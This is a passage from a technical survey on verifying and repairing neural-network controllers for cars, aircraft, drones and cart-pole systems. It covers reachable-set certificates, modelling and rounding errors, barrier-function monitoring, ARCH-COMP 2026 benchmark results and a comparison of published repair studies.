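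If no violating run is found, the next step is to tighten the analysis where it failed. CLIPPER normally stores a box after every step and switches to bounds that link several steps only where the check fails. Splitting the set comes after that, since the number of pieces can grow quickly. With 96 pieces on two benchmarks, splitting at intermediate steps as well as at the start made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume and took 15 to 25 percent more computing time.

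Changing the controller should come last because repairing a false alarm can make a safe controller worse at its task. The one-weight controller with $\theta = 0.13$ is safe for three steps, since the worst start reaches 1.225, and it accomplishes its task by bringing the start at 0.5 to 0.613. When the starting set is split into two pieces, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 1.366 and cannot certify the controller. A repair that relies on this analysis has to raise $\theta$ to 0.184, and the start at 0.5 then reaches only 0.524. Splitting the set into 16 pieces instead lowers the original controller's bound to 1.243, which is enough to certify it without a repair.

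Refinement is not always worthwhile, though, because the region of starting states near the border between safe and unsafe can need to be split into extremely small pieces. A local patch may then be better, as in the obstacle-steering test, where Kresse and colleagues obtained a certificate by changing very few cells. Retraining can change the controller's commands almost everywhere, so it is worth searching longer for a proof that the existing controller is safe before retraining it.

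### The claim that a certificate proves

For a controller $\pi$ and a plant that moves from one state to the next by $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w_k)$, a certificate proves that

$$x_k \notin \mathcal{U} \quad \text{for all } x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\; \text{all } w_0, w_1, \ldots \in W \text{ and all } k \le H.$$

Here $w_k$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and $W$ is the set of disturbances the analysis allows for. Many analyses allow for no disturbance, in which case $W$ contains only zero. A certificate for a continuous plant must also cover the states between control steps.

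The controller with $\theta = 0.13$ has a valid three-step certificate, but a small departure from any of its assumptions is enough to take the state past the limit of 1.25:

| Departure from the assumptions | Highest state |
|---|---|
| None | 1.225 at step 3 |
| The plant starts at 1.03 instead of at most 1 | 1.262 at step 3 |
| The run continues for one more step | 1.311 at step 4 |
| The plant multiplies the state by 1.22 instead of 1.2 | 1.295 at step 3 |
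| A disturbance adds up to 0.02 at every step | 1.289 at step 3 |
| The sensor reads 10 percent too low | 1.270 at step 3 |

### From a finite proof to unlimited time

A *fixed point* removes the limit on the horizon. Suppose the tool finds that the computed reachable set at step $k+1$ lies inside the one at step $k$:

$$\overline{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1} \subseteq \overline{\mathcal{R}}_k.$$

Each state in $\overline{\mathcal{R}}_k$ then moves to a state in the same set, so the plant stays in that set at every later control step. This happened with the simulated vehicle, whose box at step 23 lay inside its box at step 22. If all the sets up to that point, including the states between steps, avoid the unsafe set, the loop is safe for all time.

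The check that each set lies inside the previous one can fail even for a loop that is safe forever. With $\theta = 0.3$, the one-weight loop shrinks the state by 10 percent per step. The starting set $[0.5, 1]$ becomes $[0.45, 0.9]$, and because the lower end keeps falling, no set ever lies inside the previous one. Starting from the larger set $[0, 1]$ fixes this, since the next set is $[0, 0.9]$, but only if the analysis tracks how the command depends on the state. Plain interval arithmetic gives $[-0.3, 1.2]$, which is not inside $[0, 1]$.

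In the cruise-control experiments, Kresse and colleagues allowed up to 200 steps, and every run reached a fixed point within that limit. The resulting proofs cover unlimited time, but only while the other assumptions hold. For example, a proof stops applying to a car once its brakes have worn so much that the plant equations no longer describe it.

### Errors in the plant model, the sensors and the time steps

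The usual protection against an inaccurate plant model is to certify the controller for a range of plants. In the one-weight example, if the factor 1.2 could be as high as 1.22, safety over three steps requires $\theta \ge 0.143$. This extra caution can make the repair impossible. If the factor could also be as low as 1.18, the task of reaching 0.6 requires $\theta \le 0.117$, and no value of $\theta$ meets both requirements. The range has to come from measurements of the real plant, and the verifier cannot check whether it is wide enough.

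Control engineers have long been concerned about hidden errors of this kind. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) describes a method of constructing controllers that accounts for an imprecise plant model, discrete time steps and finite-precision arithmetic together. Repair methods for neural controllers usually account for only some of these, if any.

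Sensor error changes the state the controller receives, so the command must be safe for every reading the sensor could give. Everett and colleagues include both measurement noise and disturbances in their reachable sets. If a controller has one command per grid cell, a tiny error near a grid line can abruptly switch it to the neighbouring cell's command, and a patch that brakes in one cell may then not act. A sound analysis would have to try the command of every cell the reading could fall in.

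Time steps can introduce errors too. CLIPPER's certificates apply to plants that Akinwande and colleagues advance with the forward Euler method, which holds the rates of change constant during each step. For the car-following plant, this method omits the term $0.005\,a$ from the gap. At a relative acceleration of 100 m/s² in either direction, the error is half a metre per step. Even exact values at the steps can miss a collision between them, as with the car that collided halfway through a control step. Ruling out such collisions also requires an enclosure of the motion between steps.

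### Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed controller

Computers round most results, which can affect both the proof and the controller. Many verifiers account for rounding errors in the proof by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Solvers for problems with binary variables can be less reliable because some use unsound shortcuts.

Careful rounding in the verifier does not guarantee that its bounds hold for the deployed controller. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that bounds that are correct for a network in exact real-number arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on a machine. The result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision with rounding down, evaluating from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run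 to the next. They study networks that classify inputs, but controllers use the same arithmetic.

The practical remedy is to prove safety for every command within a distance $\delta$ of the network's exact output, then build an implementation whose error stays below $\delta$. In the one-weight example with $\theta = 0.13$, an error of up to $\delta$ in each command can raise the highest state at step 3 by as much as $3.215\,\delta$. The margin is 0.025, so the certificate holds for errors of up to about 0.0077. For one controller, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) reports worst-case rounding errors of 0.146 with 16-bit numbers and 0.000017 with 32-bit numbers. If the one-weight controller had errors of these sizes, its certificate would hold only for the 32-bit version.

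*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) applies this idea to certificates that cover unlimited time. It treats safety as a game in which one player chooses the command and the other chooses the error. A safety rule is *robust* if every state it allows has at least one command that stays safe whatever the error.

Some rules that are safe in exact arithmetic fail this test. A simple example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. At the wall, its only safe speed is zero, and the slightest positive error causes a collision. Slowing down earlier does not help, because repeated errors can still push the robot into the wall. Retraining cannot fix this, but a robust rule exists if the robot can also reverse.

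The cruise-control rule from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* has a similar flaw. It permits states in which the car can avoid a collision only by braking at exactly the maximum rate. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, for example, braking at 99 m/s² instead of 100 increases the stopping distance from 2 metres to 2.02. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule, proved that it is safe and robust, and verified an existing network against it for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes under exact arithmetic. A separate tool then generated an implementation that uses 31- and 32-bit numbers and provably stays within the error bound.

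They also verified a cruise controller that chooses between full braking, coasting and full acceleration. Any error can change the controller's choice in some states near a decision boundary, so they had to prove that a change is harmless wherever it can occur. For two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, allowing for errors raised the verification time from 16 to 19 minutes for one and from 19 to 27 minutes for the other.

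A repair can use the same approach by including $\delta$ in every verification round. Generating the implementations took Teuber and colleagues 1.5 to 2 hours per network, so it makes sense to generate them only once, after the repair cycle has ended. The new weights need their own rounding analysis even if the original controller had one. ReachECO's logic circuits largely avoid this problem, since the deployed circuit computes exactly the commands that the verifier analysed.

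### Repair when the plant is unknown

All of these proofs need plant equations. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, consider a plant that the engineer can run but cannot describe. They train the controller together with a second network, a *barrier function* $B$, which should satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state.
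- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state.
- $\dot{B}(x) + B(x) \ge 0$ wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes along the trajectory.

The third condition prevents $B$ from falling below zero, because $B$ cannot decrease once it reaches zero. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the plant can never enter the unsafe set. Without plant equations, nobody can check them everywhere, so a monitor checks the states that the plant visits. It estimates $\dot{B}$ from two consecutive observations:

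$$\dot{B}(x_n) \approx \frac{B(x_{n+1}) - B(x_n)}{t_{n+1} - t_n}.$$

The monitor records every state where the plant is unsafe or a condition fails, and the repair retrains both networks on those states. A condition can fail before the plant becomes unsafe, so the repair can change earlier commands without computing a losing set. A second version of the monitor also estimates how soon a violation could occur.

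Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. They monitored 1,000 runs for the repair and evaluated the repaired controller on 50 more. The safety rate is the share of time the drone spends outside the unsafe set.

| Controller | Safety rate | Time with $B \ge 0$ | Time with the third condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
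| Retrained on unsafe states only | 96.61% | – | – |
| Retrained with the basic monitor | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Retrained with the predictive monitor, best values | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

The basic monitor achieved a higher safety rate than the simpler baseline with 548 recorded states instead of 878. This suggests that the barrier function supplied useful information about where to intervene. The drone still spent 0.87 percent of its time in the unsafe set, or about one second in a two-minute run. The third condition also failed more than 8 percent of the time even in the best case, so the repaired barrier function does not prove safety.

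The repair cycle ends when the monitor finds no more violations, but this does not prove that the controller is safe in states the plant did not visit. Yu and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee correctness and could in principle make a controller worse, although they never observed this. They recommend it for controllers that already have a safety rate of at least 90 percent.

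## What has been shown on cart-pole, aircraft and vehicle benchmarks

A repaired controller can be certified only if some verifier can analyse it together with its plant. The ARCH-COMP competition is a good guide to what verifiers can analyse, because its problems are public and every tool runs on the same hardware. The 2026 entrants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues report the tools' results on 12 benchmarks, seven of which are the most relevant to cars, aircraft and cart-pole.

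### The test systems

| System | State variables | Control step | Starting set | Requirement | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | Gaps of 79 to 100 m, ego speeds of 30 to 30.2 m/s | Keep 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel | 50 steps |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 1 s | Intruder 129 to 133 ft below, four descent rates | Stay more than 100 ft apart vertically | 10 steps |
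| Airplane | 12 | 0.1 s | Three velocities and three angles, each from 0 to 1 | Sideways position and angles within ±1 | 20 steps |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | Positions and velocities within ±0.4 | Climb to an altitude of 0.94 to 1.06 and stay there | 50 steps |
| Docking | 4 | 1 s | 70 to 106 m away on each axis, velocities within ±0.28 m/s | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance | 40 steps |
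| Navigation | 4 | 0.2 s | At rest, both coordinates from 2.9 to 3.1 | Avoid a square obstacle and end in the goal | 30 steps |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.02 s | Position and angle within ±0.1, their rates within ±0.05 | Position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 to 10 s | 500 steps |

In cart-pole, a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole hinged on top of it. In the competition version, the controller has to bring the cart and pole almost to rest and keep them there. This version has no unsafe set in the strict sense.

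ACAS Xu, the aircraft system that Yang and colleagues repaired, is not in the table because its standard properties don't involve a plant. VerticalCAS, a related closed-loop system, has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The current network outputs an advisory on whether to climb or descend, and the pilot picks an acceleration from a short list that depends on that advisory.

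All these networks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest number of inputs is 12.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Airplane | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s | – |
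| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown | – |
| Docking | Unknown, 95 s | – | Unknown | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |
| Cart-pole | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown | – | – |

(CROWN-Reach's cart-pole entry appears under the name "Balancing".)

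The number of state variables does not predict how hard a benchmark is to verify. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor property in half a minute but failed on docking, which has four variables and linear plant equations. The tools also differ widely on the same problem. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide, or a trillionth of the volume. Ten rounds of verification in a repair cycle would take under six minutes with CORA and almost ten hours with CROWN-Reach.

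Docking remains unsolved. CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown" in 2025 and again in 2026, and no other entrant reported a result. Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit, which no other benchmark has. The starting set also leaves very little room for surplus. The limit is

$$0.2 + 0.002054\,r \text{ m/s},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the dock in metres. At the nearest corner of the starting set, $r$ is 99 metres and the limit is 0.403 m/s, while the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. An over-approximation that is 0.01 m/s too wide there already overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach did find a proof after halving the range of both velocities, which raises that margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s.

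CORA's cart-pole proof covers only part of the original set of starting states: 40 percent of its width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6 percent of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the short control step is the reason, because it means the analysis needs 500 passes through the network and plant, and each pass can add to the overestimate of the reachable states.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single states. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster and CROWN-Reach's six times faster, and JuliaReach could verify only the second controller. A repair that makes a controller easier to bound could therefore matter as much as one that changes its path.

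immrax's times are for a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously. On the single pendulum, another of the 12 benchmarks, this assumption reverses the result. The other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement with a new command every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a run that misses it under continuous updates.

Progress over the past year has been mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware as the year before, and almost every verdict was unchanged. JuliaReach's time fell from 40 to 14 minutes on a double pendulum and from 232 to 66 seconds on one TORA property. A fifth tool, NNV, took part only in 2025 and solved nothing that the other four left unsolved.

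### Which failures a repair could fix

The airplane controller needs repair because three tools each found a run that violates the requirement. In JuliaReach's run, the violation occurs within seven control steps. The docking controller may not need repair, since nobody has shown that it does anything wrong.

CORA could not determine whether one of the two controllers in the double pendulum benchmark was safe, but CROWN-Reach proved it safe in 67 seconds after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces. An engineer with only the CORA result might have repaired that controller unnecessarily.

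Some VerticalCAS failures cannot be repaired at all. If the aircraft starts $s_0$ feet above the intruder, descends at $d$ feet per second and accelerates upward at $a$, the separation after $k$ seconds is

$$s_k = s_0 - d\,k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,k^2.$$

No advisory allows an acceleration greater than a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². At a descent rate of 28.5 ft/s, even an aircraft that starts at the maximum height of 133 feet falls to 97.5 feet after two seconds. It cannot dive past the intruder either, because it would spend several seconds inside the forbidden zone. Every start at this descent rate is therefore in the losing set, whatever the networks advise. At 25.5 ft/s, the starts below about 129.5 feet are also in the losing set. The tools correctly reported violations at both rates, but retraining the networks could never produce a certificate for these starting sets.

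A repair could help at 22.5 ft/s. The tools proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation for a pilot who picks the one that brings the aircraft closer. An ordinary climb advisory lets the pilot accelerate at a quarter of gravity, which reduces the distance from the lowest start to 97.7 feet after three seconds. A strengthened climb advisory requires a third of gravity and would keep the aircraft at least 105 feet away.

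The VerticalCAS proofs are also weaker than the original requirement. The requirement covers every choice the pilot could make, while the proofs assume one fixed rule for choosing the acceleration. Even a proof for the "worst" rule does not cover all the others, because each acceleration also affects which advisory comes next.

### Trainify: training and verifying on a grid

The most detailed evidence on verified cart-pole control comes from *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022), a method that trains new networks. It divides the state space into box-shaped cells and trains a network that gives one command per cell. The network receives the lower and upper ends of the current cell in each variable rather than the exact state, so a cart-pole network has eight inputs instead of four. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms work with this change.

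The method repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on the current grid.
2. For every cell that the system can enter, bound the states one step later and draw an arrow to each cell that this box overlaps.
3. Check the required properties on the resulting graph.
4. If a property fails, split the cells where it fails and resume training on the finer grid.

Mountain Car gives an example of the second step. Take a cell with positions from 0 to 0.2, velocities from 0 to 0.02 and the command 0.001. The plant equations are

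$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + 0.001 - 0.0025\cos(3p),$$

so the next position lies between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which leaves out some reachable values.) The program draws an arrow to every cell that overlaps this box.

Because the graph has finitely many cells, the check can cover unlimited time. It can also prove that something eventually happens, for example that the car reaches the hilltop. However, the graph adds surplus because it does not record where in a cell the system is. Every step starts again from the whole cell, so the graph can contain paths that no real trajectory follows.

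Jin and colleagues split a cell and retrain after a failure without first checking whether it is a false alarm. They accept the additional rounds and argue that the finer grid improves performance. To limit the number of cells, they split only the variables that the property mentions. For cart-pole these are the cart's position and the pole's angle, so a cell becomes four pieces instead of 16. But whether the pole falls also depends on how fast it is turning, and this rule never splits cells by turning speed.

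The guarantee depends on the bounds in the second step. Jin and colleagues compute them with SciPy, a general numerical library. A numerical optimiser can stop at a local maximum and return a box that is too small. A strict certificate would therefore need bounds proven to enclose every next state. The plants also advance in discrete steps, so the motion between steps is unchecked.

### The cart-pole results

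The cart-pole property requires the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 0.21 radians of upright for $n$ steps. Jin and colleagues do not give $n$, so the length of the guarantee is unknown. They trained one network with Trainify and one with the conventional version of the same algorithm, each with three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

Trainify took 3,266 seconds to verify its network, its longest time in any of the tests. In simulation, that network never violated the property, while the conventional network violated it 12 times. Both networks had an average reward of 500, so a high reward was poor evidence of safety. With only one network of each kind, the result does not show how much the number of violations varies between training runs. Training took 135 seconds per round with Trainify and 101 seconds without it.

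Jin and colleagues also tested five other systems, which gave 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify verified all 16. For the conventional networks, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 verified eight and returned "unknown" for two. It does not support the type of property in the other six, including the cart-pole one.

| System | Hidden layers | Trainify's check | Verisig 2.0 on the conventional network |
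|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, reach the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 27 s | 46 s |
| Mountain Car, reach the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| B1, reach the target | 2 × 20 | 89 s | 4.6 s |
| TORA, stay in bounds | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |
| Cart-pole, stay in bounds | 3 × 64 | 3,266 s | Not supported |

Trainify's checking time hardly depends on the size of the network, because the check needs only one command per cell. It depends on the number of cells, which explains why Verisig was faster on the small network for B1, a standard nonlinear test plant with two state variables. In the ten comparisons of reward, Trainify's networks scored slightly higher in four, the same in four and lower in two. Their reward also fell more slowly when Jin and colleagues added moderate noise to the state, since a slightly wrong reading often lies in the same cell as the true state.

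BBReach, by a team that included some of the same researchers, kept one command per cell but replaced the graph with boxes propagated from a starting set. Kresse and colleagues then used this kind of analysis to repair existing controllers. Their three test systems do not include cart-pole, and no other published work appears to repair an existing cart-pole network and certify the closed loop.

Trainify's cycle is close to repair, since every round after the first changes a network that has failed verification. However, its loss has no term that preserves earlier behaviour, and the cycle cannot start from an ordinary network because such a network does not give one command per cell.

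Starting with the competition's cart-pole network would take a lot of computation. Covering the full starting set with pieces of the size that CORA verified would take three per variable, or 81 in total. At 227 seconds each, a single pass would take about five hours, and CORA has not been shown to verify the outer pieces.

### The repair studies side by side

"Closed loop" in the table means the analysis included a model of the plant. Several of the studies trained new controllers instead of repairing existing ones, but they contributed techniques that could be used for repair.

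| Study | System | Existing network repaired? | What the check covered | Horizon | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ACAS Xu, rocket lander | Yes | Outputs only | None | All 35 ACAS Xu networks and all 15 lander repairs passed |
| Chung and Kousik | Object with controlled acceleration | Yes | Closed loop | Unlimited | Safe set made invariant in 12.6 s |
| Vlantis and colleagues | Robot in two rooms | Yes | Closed loop | One step | Possible unsafe next states cut by 31 to 85%, no certificate |
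| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Car with controlled steering | Yes | Closed loop, by a distance bound | 7 steps | One failing state repaired in 8.4 s |
| Majd and colleagues | Hospital robot, ankle prosthesis | Yes | Samples only | None | 97.8% of robot samples free of collisions |
| Lu and colleagues | Underwater vehicle, Mountain Car | Yes | Closed loop | Finite run | Verified boxes rose from 141 to 173 of 2,000 and from 366 to 469 of 900 |
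| Yu and colleagues | Delivery drone | Yes | Monitored runs only | None | Time outside the unsafe set rose from 94.0 to 99.1% |
| Guan and Li | Driving policy | Frozen, with a correction added | Simulated scenarios only | None | Unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140 of 1,708 |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Vehicle, quadrotor | No | Closed loop | 20 to 40 steps | Computed boxes avoided the obstacles |
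| Wu and colleagues | Cars, quadrotors | No | Closed loop, with a learned plant model | 15 to 80 steps | All starting cells verified |
| Jin and colleagues | Cart-pole and five others | No | Closed loop | $n$ steps for cart-pole | All 16 checks passed |
| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control, docking, Car2D | Yes, logic circuits | Closed loop | Unlimited for cruise control, until arrival for docking | All nine controllers certified, eight after repair |

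The success rates in the last column cannot be ranked, even where two studies use the same name for a system. The competition's cruise-control problem has six state variables and requires a gap of 52 metres at 30 m/s. Kresse and colleagues' version has two state variables and extremely strong brakes, and only requires that the cars do not collide, so a proof for one version does not apply to the other. All four competition tools also proved the competition's controller safe without changes, so it needs no repair.

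Percentages depend on the starting set too. CORA's cart-pole result covers all of the reduced starting set but 2.6 percent of the original one. Wu and colleagues' 100 percent and the much lower shares for Lu and colleagues also refer to starting sets the researchers chose for different plants, networks and horizons.

Prior information can affect run time more than the choice of method does. ReachECO's mean time on the same cruise-control task ranged from 3 to 163 seconds, depending on what information it was given about the losing set. The type of network also affects run time, because ReachECO's circuits are easier to bound than ordinary networks.

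The studies also measure preserved behaviour differently, so their figures cannot be converted into one another. Yang and colleagues count unchanged advisories, Lu and colleagues count the starting boxes that keep their proofs, and Kresse and colleagues measure changes in commands.

A fair comparison would give every repair method the same failing controllers, plant equations, starting set, unsafe set and horizon. The organisers would first confirm each failure with a violating run and exclude starts in the losing set. The airplane controller and VerticalCAS at 22.5 ft/s are good candidates. Docking should wait until a tool can be used to determine whether its controller is unsafe. Methods that need a grid could start from a grid controller trained to imitate the common network, and the organisers would report the loss from that conversion separately.

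One independent verifier would then check every repaired controller with the same time limit. The results would list the share of the starting set covered by a proof before and after the repair, the number of earlier proofs lost, the change in task performance, and the total time including verification. Methods that receive a losing set or a known escape command would need a separate category. The competition already supplies common hardware and public plant models, but it still lacks a standard file format for the whole problem, which Sasaki and colleagues name as a goal for future years.
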